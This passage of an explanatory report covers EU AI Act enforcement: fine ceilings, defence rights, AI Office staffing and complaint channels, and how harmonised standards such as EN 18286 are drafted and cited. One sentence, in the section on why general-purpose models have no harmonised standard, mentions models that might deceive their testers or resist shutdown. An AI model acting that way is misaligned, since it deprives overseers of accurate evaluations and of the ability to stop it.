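*Article 101* in the European Commission's edition of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit is

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover is less than that. A fine of this size could harm a small developer much more than a large one. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, €15 million is three-quarters of a year's revenue.

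The same maximum applies to all four kinds of breach: infringing the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information or answering it incorrectly, ignoring a corrective measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. Article 101 does not contain the lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million that Christoph gives for failures to provide information or access. His figures match those in Article 99, which covers misleading information about AI systems. A lower maximum might make it cheaper for a company with something to hide to refuse than to cooperate.

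To fine a provider, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and must take account of commitments made under the code of practice. The Act does not say how much signing the code should reduce a fine. A signatory that had followed most of the code could reasonably expect a lower fine, but one that had ignored it might not.

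The limit on fines is lower than in some other EU laws. As Christoph notes, fines can reach 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and 4% under the EU's data protection law.

### How a provider can defend itself

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the implementing regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that only contain evidence. Fifty pages should be enough for a dispute over a missing document, but might not be enough to defend the complete risk assessment of an advanced model.

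The provider receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets removed. As a rule, only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file without redactions, and they must not share what they read with the provider. Within a week of getting access, they can ask for a version of a document that they may show the provider, but the Commission grants this only in exceptional cases. Neither the provider nor these outside advisers can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities and the scientific panel.

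These limits protect the secrets of others, such as a competitor or a customer that has complained. They also make the defence harder, because the engineers who built the model may be the only ones who can spot a technical mistake in a document they aren't allowed to read. The Commission consulted on a draft of the regulation between 12 March and 9 April 2026. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm CMS, draws attention to the combination of broad access for the Commission and "tightly structured defence rights" for companies.

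A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the breach ends. Any investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a breach ends in June 2027, the Commission has until June 2032, but a request sent to the company in June 2030 would move the deadline to June 2035. Further requests could move it to June 2037 at the latest, not counting time when a case is before the Court.

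### Where the AI Office gets its information

Article 89 of the Act allows the AI Office to monitor model providers on its own initiative, which includes checking whether signatories keep to the code. The office also depends on other people to report possible problems for it to investigate.

The scientific panel is the AI Office's most expert source of information. Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. The Commission informs the AI Board and may then use any of its powers to investigate, but does not have to. The Commission had not announced any alert by early December 2026.

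The AI Office opened three other channels at the start of enforcement. They are described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026):

- Anyone, whether a person or an organisation, can use the complaint tool to report a provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises.
- People who work with a provider of models or systems can report violations securely through the whistleblower tool, and can stay anonymous.
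- Companies that build on a general-purpose model have their own channel for complaints about the model's provider.

The complaint tool covers AI systems, so a member of the public who thinks a model itself breaks the rules has no equivalent form. This gap matters less because most people use a model through a chatbot made by the same company, and the AI Office supervises those chatbots.

Companies that build on a model are well placed to notice problems. The software firm with the CV-ranking tool, for example, would soon notice if it had not received the documentation it needs. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) tells such a firm to explain why it qualifies, give reasons for its complaint and, where possible, attach evidence. The firm can write in any official EU language. If the complaint leads to proceedings and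 the Commission later wants to close them, the firm can give its views first.

The firm must identify itself, however, and this may put some companies off, because the supplier could raise its prices or end the contract, and the firm may not be able to replace it. The Commission promises confidentiality, but documents that the firm submits voluntarily may later become part of the file, where the supplier's outside lawyers can read them. An employee of the supplier who uses the whistleblower tool has better protection and probably knows more. In the incidents of 2026, for example, people inside OpenAI noticed warning signs weeks before anyone outside did.

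### Stronger powers over AI systems

The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office separate powers over the AI systems it supervises, which include ChatGPT and the AI features of very large online platforms. These powers, set out in Articles 75a to 75d, go further in several respects than its powers over models.

AI Office officials can inspect a company's premises in the EU, where they may examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether it is needed or demand information from the AI Office's file. The Office can also inspect remotely, which matters because many providers keep their engineers and servers outside the EU.

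The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system, explain how it works and preserve documents. It can also accept binding commitments, as it can with models. If a company breaks the rules or its commitments, the Office can fine it and order it to comply.

The AI Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company delays obeying an order. A company with an annual turnover of €40 billion could owe about €5.5 million for each day it refused to submit to an inspection, or roughly €164 million after 30 days. Because the total grows while the company waits, periodic penalties are better than a single fine at making it hand over a document quickly.

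Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for inspections of premises in investigations of models. The AI Office could enter a company's Dublin office to investigate its chatbot, but not to investigate the model the chatbot runs on. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties where it explains how to set the amount, but it explicitly empowers the Commission only to impose fines.

In practice, an inspection of a chatbot and a case about its underlying model may be hard to separate. The Office may use the information it collects under Article 75a "only for the purpose of this Regulation", but the same regulation contains the duties on model providers, so the Office seems to be allowed to use documents from a chatbot inspection in a case about the model. A company would probably object that the Office had used the inspection to get around the limits on its powers over models.

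For now, the new powers cover a fairly narrow range of duties. The rules on banned practices and transparency already apply, so the AI Office could investigate a chatbot that does not tell users they are talking to a machine. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the Office will also be responsible for the outside assessment that some of these systems need before they can be sold.

A national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach involving one of these systems can send the AI Office a reasoned request to act. The Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

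The Commission has also drafted procedural rules for these cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission published the draft on 12 October, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. The draft largely follows the rules for models. Companies would see the full file only through outside advisers. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a total of ten years.

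### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, took these figures from Virkkunen's reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. After revelations about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

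Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced for its tasks and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than the whole Office has now, and much of its present staff works on other things. The safety unit alone would have to roughly quadruple to reach 160, but the gap is somewhat smaller because the unit for regulation and compliance presumably also works on models.

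The code's drafters expected 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk models. If there are 15, a unit of 40 has fewer than three people per company. The staff must read Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, hold the compliance dialogues and, since August, assess the answers to formal requests. The number of systemic-risk models is also rising, and the Office must now supervise AI systems too.

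A full evaluation of a model would take much more work, and companies have whole teams that know the model and its tools. The AI Office does not need to repeat all of a company's tests, since it can concentrate on the results it doubts. But to tell which results deserve doubt, it needs people who have run such tests themselves.

Part of this expertise can come from outside. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. He will support model testing and evaluation as well as "innovation and adoption", so even this post combines supervision with promotion. The scientific panel and contracted evaluators can help too. But Christoph warns that independent people who can evaluate the most advanced models are even scarcer than the Office's own staff. The Office must compete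 for them with the companies, which need external evaluators to comply with the code.

Virkkunen told Müller that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides further support. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. The Commission adds on its FAQ page that the AI Office has set up the "structures and competencies" it needs to use its powers. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the Office consists only of lawyers, but it is weaker on capacity because it does not include how many staff could run an evaluation or how many companies they could investigate at once. Cybersecurity expertise is also of limited use for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

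The legislators responded to the concern about resources by adding a paragraph to Article 64 that says the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". The paragraph sets no amount and leaves that decision to the EU's normal budget procedure. In cases about AI systems, the Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 contain no similar rule for cases about models, which are probably more expensive.

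The AI Office has acted quickly despite its small staff, sending its first requests three weeks after its powers began. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its first case against a large platform, X, within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023. The Commission imposed no fines in the first year, but he argues that companies took the law more seriously once they saw requests and preliminary findings. The team that handled those cases was larger and had experience of competition law. If the Commission opens investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, as Bloomberg expects, it will be moving at a similar pace with fewer people, in a field where neither it nor the companies have agreed methods for measuring what went wrong.

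## How a European standard is written and gains legal force

Providers of high-risk systems are meant to rely on harmonised standards; they have no code of practice like the one for models. The first of these standards gained legal effect on 14 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert lists it as EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard that the Commission cited through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission first asked for it in May 2023.

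A standard normally goes through five steps. The Commission requests it, a committee drafts it, anyone interested can comment on the draft, the national standards bodies vote, and the Commission assesses the final text and decides whether to cite it.

### What the Commission asked for

The Commission made its first request on 22 May 2023, while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act. CEN and CENELEC were free to refuse but accepted. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with a second, which covers the same ten areas and adapts the instructions to the final text of the Act.

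The text gives the two organisations until 31 August 2025 to deliver everything, about ten weeks after the Commission adopted it. That date looks like a mistake, since the same document allows them two months just to update their work programme. A September 2025 presentation to national officials on JTC 21's work gave the deadline as August 2026 (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The request expires on 28 February 2027. A standard finished after that would probably need an extension or a new request, because a European standard counts as harmonised only if the Commission has asked for it.

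The standards must turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into technical specifications, with test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. They must suit many kinds of system, so they have to offer a range of technical solutions that providers can choose from. They must also take account of the costs for small companies.

Some of the instructions correct likely misunderstandings. For example, "accuracy" means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and statistical accuracy is only one way to measure it. A hiring tool that matches past recruiters' decisions 95% of the time might still be bad at finding suitable cashiers if those recruiters were bad at it.

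The request also defines "state of the art" less strictly than the code of practice does. It uses the term for what the field accepts as good practice, which need not include experimental research, whereas the code means the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. The provider of a hiring tool therefore has to keep up with established methods, while the developer of a systemic-risk model has to keep up with new ones.

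### Drafting in the joint committee

JTC 21 has participants from more than 20 countries, who divide the drafting among working groups. One group, for instance, handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The committee works towards consensus, so its members keep discussing a clause until no important party still firmly opposes it.

The European Commission watches this work closely. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's regulation unit. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

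### Public enquiry and formal vote

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Anyone can comment, but comments go through the national standards bodies, which are asked to pass on only those that reflect a national consensus. A small charity may therefore have to persuade others in its country before its objection reaches CEN and CENELEC.

The committee then normally revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final version. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish it.

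### The Commission's assessment and citation

The Commission decided to assess the AI standards itself, with help from its research service, the Joint Research Centre, rather than rely on outside consultants as it often does. It uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product rather than the competence or resources of the company. That last criterion is hard to apply to a standard on quality management, which covers how a company organises its work.

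The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it can't rewrite the technical content, because the drafting belongs to the standards bodies.

A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks a cited standard doesn't fully meet the requirements the standard is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption of conformity covers

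Each standard has an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists relevant requirements that the standard covers only partly or not at all. The presumption of conformity applies only as far as the annex shows that the standard covers a requirement. If one standard depends on another for part of a requirement, a provider has to apply both. Where a standard's definitions differ from the Act's, the Act's prevail.

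Suppose the software firm with the hiring tool follows a cited standard on human oversight. An authority that doubts whether recruiters can override the tool's rankings in practice would first check whether the firm had applied the relevant clauses. If the firm had, the authority would need evidence that the tool breaks the law anyway, such as a test in which recruiters failed to notice obviously bad rankings. The presumption does not protect the firm under other laws, such as those against discrimination at work.

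Without a cited standard, the firm has to show for itself that it meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV requires the firm's technical documentation to describe in detail the solutions it chose to meet them. For human oversight, the firm would need to explain what recruiters see, when they can intervene and how it knows they do so in practice. It may cite an unfinished draft or an international standard, but the authority doesn't have to accept either as sufficient.

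### Why the existing ISO standards were not enough

CEN and CENELEC could build on AI standards already published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Under an agreement with ISO, CEN can adopt an ISO text in full. European bodies usually prefer to do this because it saves work and lets companies follow the same standard everywhere.

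The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission concluded that it could not cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system because of "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

In ISO's management standards, risk broadly means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the AI Act, it means the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The software firm might calculate that few rejected applicants will find out why they were rejected, and fewer will sue. Unfair rejection could then be a minor risk to the firm's objectives but a serious risk under the Act, even if it never cost the firm any money.

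A company could use ISO/IEC 42001 to protect applicants by making that one of its objectives, but the standard leaves this optional, while the Act requires it. The June 2025 request therefore allows CEN and CENELEC to base their work on international standards only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse some of their procedures, but they can't treat them as proof of compliance.

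### Why the work ran late

The first request set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays in September 2024, weeks after the Act entered into force.

The slides for the Council give three reasons for the delay: the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The Commission also contributed by requesting the standards before the law was final, which gave the committee an early start but meant the experts were working towards requirements that could still change. The Commission's review then found problems in the drafts that faster administration would not have solved.

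At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on measures meant to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee, JTC 21, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard could also skip the formal vote if its public enquiry had a positive result, and JTC 21 would then deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

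The second change has the more serious drawback. A consumer group that finds a flaw during the enquiry can normally hope to have it corrected before publication. Under the exceptional procedure, the flaw could remain in the published standard, and companies could gain the presumption of conformity by following that standard until a new version replaced it. The national bodies would also lose the chance to reject the final text. The small drafting group has a similar problem, because experts who are "already active" are more likely to come from organisations that can afford to send someone to meetings for years.

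CEN-CENELEC replies that the working groups still see each draft and can comment before the enquiry, which remains open to everyone. It calls the measures exceptional and temporary, and says it consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. As a further safeguard, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard if its assessment finds a serious flaw.

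Speed also had some value for the public. If the rules had begun in August 2026 without standards, companies would have had to invent their own methods, and authorities would have had to judge each one separately. But the postponement of the high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed a month after the boards' decision, removed much of the reason for skipping the vote.

### Common specifications, the Commission's fallback

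Under Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't comply with the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. It can do so only if it also has not cited a suitable standard and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable time.

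Common specifications also bring the presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they are somewhat closer to binding rules than harmonised standards are. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications that the standard replaces.

CEN and CENELEC had missed their first deadline by the spring of 2025, but in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, lists common specifications among the tools whose delay made the postponement necessary. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of any.

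The Commission's reluctance is understandable. To write specifications for ten areas, it would have to take experts off other work, and companies might invest in following the specifications only for a standard to replace them a year later. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief on EU product law in general from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), also warns that the legal question of copyright is still unresolved, and that there is a risk of fragmentation if the EU extends the use of common specifications before it reforms its rules on standardisation.

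The Commission has now begun that reform by proposing a new regulation on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The proposal deals with common specifications and would add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late for most of the AI standards now in preparation.

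### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 for a report in January 2025. According to Euronews, 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the members. Almost a quarter of these were from American companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society groups made up 9% of all members.

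The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that in a survey by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both figures may be right. If the consultants in the first count described themselves as independent in the survey, that alone could explain the difference, because without them companies account for only 38% of the 143 members. A consultant may be independent or working for a large technology company. Outsiders can't check, because the survey results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform and the membership list there doesn't include employers. The Commission told the Ombudsman it has no official statistics either.

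Participant numbers are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group ECOS mostly just follows the work. Children's rights and equality organisations take part too.

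These groups have little money for the task. The EU gives the trade union confederation about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, only a small part of which concern AI, and gives ANEC €1.37 million. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process. A large company can more easily pay several specialists to attend meetings for three years.

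The Commission defends industry's role by saying that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. The Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must have no conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but disclosing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients would exclude nobody.

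### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's inquiry

CEN and CENELEC rules keep working documents inside the organisations. Under their code of conduct, participants also may not reveal who said what, or who the speaker works for, unless the official minutes contain that information or the person agrees. These rules may help participants compromise, but they prevent the public from learning which company argued for a weaker clause.

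In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It cited *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law. The Observatory argued that if standards are law, the Commission must ensure that the public can see how they are written. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards contain or how the standards bodies write them.

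Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry that September with a list of questions. In its reply, the Commission accepted a larger role than its earlier answer had suggested. It recognised its duty to monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts, but maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. It also argued that releasing drafts, agendas and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, and that there was no overriding public interest in releasing them because they have no legal effect.

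Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public might have an overriding interest in minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

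The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and its review of the finished texts was meaningful. But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions.

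The Ombudsman thus found no wrongdoing by the Commission but gave some support to the Observatory's main demand. She can't force the Commission to act on her suggestions, and the Commission can't simply order two private organisations to publish their minutes. The Commission has some leverage over them, though, because it pays for part of their work and writes the requests.

### Paying to read the rules

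CEN and CENELEC's national members sell the standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as a PDF for purchase. A job applicant who wants to know what the maker of a hiring tool had to do may therefore have to pay to read a text that affects her legal position.

The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had brought the case. The Commission accepts that it must release such standards on request, but only after they have been cited. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026, but the Commission does not have to release drafts of the other standards.

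The ruling makes access possible, but requesting a standard is still inconvenient and takes time. CEN and CENELEC still generally restrict copying and distributing standards, subject to the judgment. These restrictions protect sales, which are part of their business model. If the EU wants everyone to be able to read the standards freely, it may have to replace some of that income.

### Should engineers settle questions of rights?

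European standards have traditionally dealt with matters such as the strength of a lift cable, which engineers can test with results that few people dispute. The AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights, on which technical experts have no special authority. In *Inclusive AI governance*, an Ada Lovelace Institute discussion paper, Galvagna (2023) warned before the first request that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret these rights.

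Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 6% of qualified men and 9% of qualified women. An engineer can measure both rates and test whether the difference could be due to chance. But whether a gap of three percentage points is acceptable is a question about equality, which democratic societies usually leave to legislators and courts. A standard that set a limit would leave the decision to the committee, while one that told the provider to choose and justify its own limit would leave it to the company.

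The Commission has acknowledged that fundamental rights "might appear as a new challenge" in product safety law, and it relies on several safeguards. In its request, it tells CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts on fundamental rights and data protection. It also assesses whether each standard protects people sufficiently, and member states and Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited.

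These safeguards would probably catch a standard that openly contradicted the Act, but they are less useful for the three-point gap. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. But those requirements rely largely on words like "appropriate", so a committee can make an important choice about rights without contradicting any of them. Common specifications would let public officials make that choice, but with further delay and less technical expertise. It might be better for the Commission to set the few limits that are about values, and for the committee to specify how to measure them.

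### Why general-purpose models have no harmonised standard

Both requests cover only high-risk systems. The Commission made the first when its proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, and the second kept the same scope even though the final Act has such a chapter. Article 40, as adopted in 2024, provides for requests on the duties of model providers "as applicable", but as of early December 2026 there is no sign that the Commission has made one.

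Time was one obstacle, because a standard requested when the Act entered into force would almost certainly have been late. The first standard for high-risk systems took more than three years from request to citation, and even the code of practice was ready only weeks before the duties for models began.

Another reason was probably the subject itself. A harmonised standard is supposed to record what a field accepts as good practice, with tests that anyone can reproduce, but developers still disagree about how to measure whether a model might deceive its testers or resist being shut down. A standard on these questions written in 2025 would have had little settled practice to record, and companies that followed it would have had the presumption of conformity even if its tests turned out to be poor. The code brings no such presumption, so the AI Office is freer to reject a method that no longer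 works.

The Commission will have to make further requests in any case. Recital 21 of the AI Omnibus calls for new standards, "without undue delay", for companies whose products fall under both the AI Act and another product law, such as makers of medical devices. The recital does not mention standards for general-purpose models.

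## What the first standard and the drafts require

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, or how a company organises its work so that its AI systems comply with the law. It sets no maximum error rate for a hiring tool and no limit on bias. CEN and CENELEC cover those subjects in six other documents, all still drafts in early December 2026.

### From draft to citation

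CEN and CENELEC approved the project in October 2024 and opened the public enquiry on 30 October 2025. According to Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, national standards bodies had until 22 January 2026 to vote and send comments. Another 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, including the European network of equality bodies, could comment.

iTeh Standards records that a formal vote closed on 11 June. The national bodies therefore had a say on the final text, even though CEN and CENELEC had decided in 2025 that delayed standards could skip this vote. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of the standard to 12 July, three months before its citation on 14 October. Providers have more than 13 months from the citation to put it into practice before the first high-risk rules apply.

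EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, although the other standards will depend on it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the standard's publication with the words "This standard changes everything", which overstates its role.

### Quality as compliance with the law

The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as the characteristics of a product or process that fulfil regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, quality also includes meeting customers' expectations.

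Under EN 18286, the hiring tool from the earlier examples has poor quality if it rejects women unfairly, even if every supermarket that buys it is happy because it is fast and finds good cashiers. A slow tool with an ugly interface could have excellent quality. Leon Smith notes that this definition surprises people who have not worked with regulatory quality systems.

### Managing the company and managing each system

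Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a webinar by the British standards and certification company BSI, divide the standard into two layers. Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 cover the management of the company. Clauses 8 and 9 cover each AI system from its first design to its retirement. (Clause numbers here are those of the October 2025 draft, and some differ in the final text.)

At company level, the software firm with the hiring tool first lists the legal requirements that apply to it and decides which of its AI systems the quality management system will cover. It then writes a compliance strategy. For each of the Act's essential requirements, such as human oversight or accuracy, it must choose one or more of four approaches:

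- a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited
- common specifications adopted by the Commission
- another standard, for example an international one
- a technical solution of its own, or one recommended by an industry body

A firm that uses either of the last two approaches must justify its measures and provide objective evidence that they meet the requirement. It must do the same for any part of a requirement that a cited standard does not fully cover. As of December 2026, only those two approaches are available for the essential requirements, because the relevant standards are unfinished and the Commission has adopted no common specifications.

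The firm's top management must adopt a quality policy, provide enough staff and time, and assign responsibilities. One specific role must be accountable for overseeing the risk management system and approving the measures that control risks. The firm may outsource tasks, but it remains responsible for them. It must write its documentation for auditors, in an official EU language, and keep it available for notified bodies and authorities.

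The clauses on individual systems follow the product's life, covering design, testing, data management and product documentation, then supply chains, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. One clause deals with environmental sustainability. When the firm checks how well it has controlled risks to fundamental rights, it can consult the people affected or groups that represent them, test the system in real conditions, or ask independent experts. The draft does not require any of these.

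Under EN 18286, each firm sets its own quality objectives, which must be verifiable. Two firms could therefore both follow the standard and sell hiring tools with very different error rates.

A company with no high-risk systems can also use the standard but may gain little from it. Naderi and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the clauses would lose their content for such a company, because Article 17 doesn't apply to it, and that another 37% would need reinterpretation. The final standard also has a narrower scope than the draft and is now "primarily intended" for organisations that provide high-risk systems.

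### What a company with ISO/IEC 42001 already has

Many companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the Act. The table compares it with EN 18286. The table's assessments of ISO/IEC 42001 follow Naderi and colleagues.

| Subject | Clause in the draft of EN 18286 | What ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities of management | 5 | Largely the same |
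| Planning and objectives | 6 | Largely the same |
| Resources and competence | 7.1, 7.2 | Largely the same |
| Strategy for complying with the Act | 4.4 | Nothing |
| Design and testing of each system | 8.3, 8.4 | Requirements for processes, with controls the company selects |
| Data management | 8.5 | Controls the company selects |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Evaluation of the organisation's own performance |
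| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | 7.3 | Nothing |

BSI sells certification for ISO/IEC 42001, so it has an interest in presenting that standard as a good start. But the text of EN 18286 supports the claim that the two standards overlap a lot. Notes in the draft describe its requirements on management commitment, quality policy and objectives as modified versions of those in ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex matches the two standards clause by clause.

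Modulos, which sells AI governance software, uses the same annex to emphasise the gaps, adding supply chains and the handling of changes to the list of subjects with no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001. The gaps matter more than the overlap for a certified company, because they concern the evidence an authority would want to see about a particular product.

The deeper difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide that a control does not suit it and explain why. Leon Smith writes that a harmonised standard must not leave such choices to the provider, because doing so would make the decision arbitrary. A certified company that never selected the controls on data management would have to introduce data procedures from scratch.

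BSI's slides also need correcting on two points. Any presumption of conformity comes from following a cited standard, which a company can do without buying a certificate, but the slides describe certification as a possible route to it. Most providers of high-risk systems in the listed areas of use can carry out the required assessment themselves, although the slides state that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need an assessment by an outside body.

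### Does EN 18286 bring the presumption of conformity?

Annex ZA links the standard's clauses to the Act. According to Leon Smith, who refers readers to that annex, the standard is intended to give the presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The clauses also touch on Article 9 (risk management), Article 72 (monitoring after sale) and Article 73 (serious incidents), because Article 17 requires procedures for all three.

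The Act's wording, however, makes it doubtful that the presumption applies to Article 17, which covers quality management systems. Under Article 40(1), high-risk systems that follow a cited standard are presumed to conform with "the requirements set out in Section 2" of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 17 is in Section 3, which contains providers' obligations. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a provider no presumption of conformity for its quality management system, even if it follows the standard closely.

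Several documents support the literal reading. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* did the same and placed quality management separately, among the obligations of providers. The draft of EN 18286 lists seven essential requirements, all from Section 2, and quality management is not among them. Article 40(1) also extends the presumption to the obligations of model providers, so the legislators knew how to include obligations when they wanted to. The AI Omnibus amended the next paragraph, Article 40(2), but apparently left this gap open.

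The best argument that the presumption covers Article 17 is that the Commission asked for a standard on quality management, assessed it and cited it. Citation is meant to give a standard legal effect, and it would have achieved almost nothing here if the presumption did not cover Article 17. A court might therefore read Article 40 in light of its purpose. But even Leon Smith, who expects the presumption to apply, writes only that the standard will "hopefully" confer it.

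The gap may matter little in practice. Without the presumption, a provider would have to prove that its quality management system is adequate, but compliance with EN 18286 would be strong evidence. The outcome would probably differ only if the standard were flawed. The Court of Justice could settle the question, but a dispute over Article 17 is unlikely before the duty applies in December 2027.

### The drafts and their dates

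The "pr" in the names of the other documents marks them as drafts. The table shows their status in early December 2026, with planned dates from iTeh Standards.

| Draft | Subject | Article served | Latest known stage | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry, which ended in Germany on 11 November 2026 | No date found |
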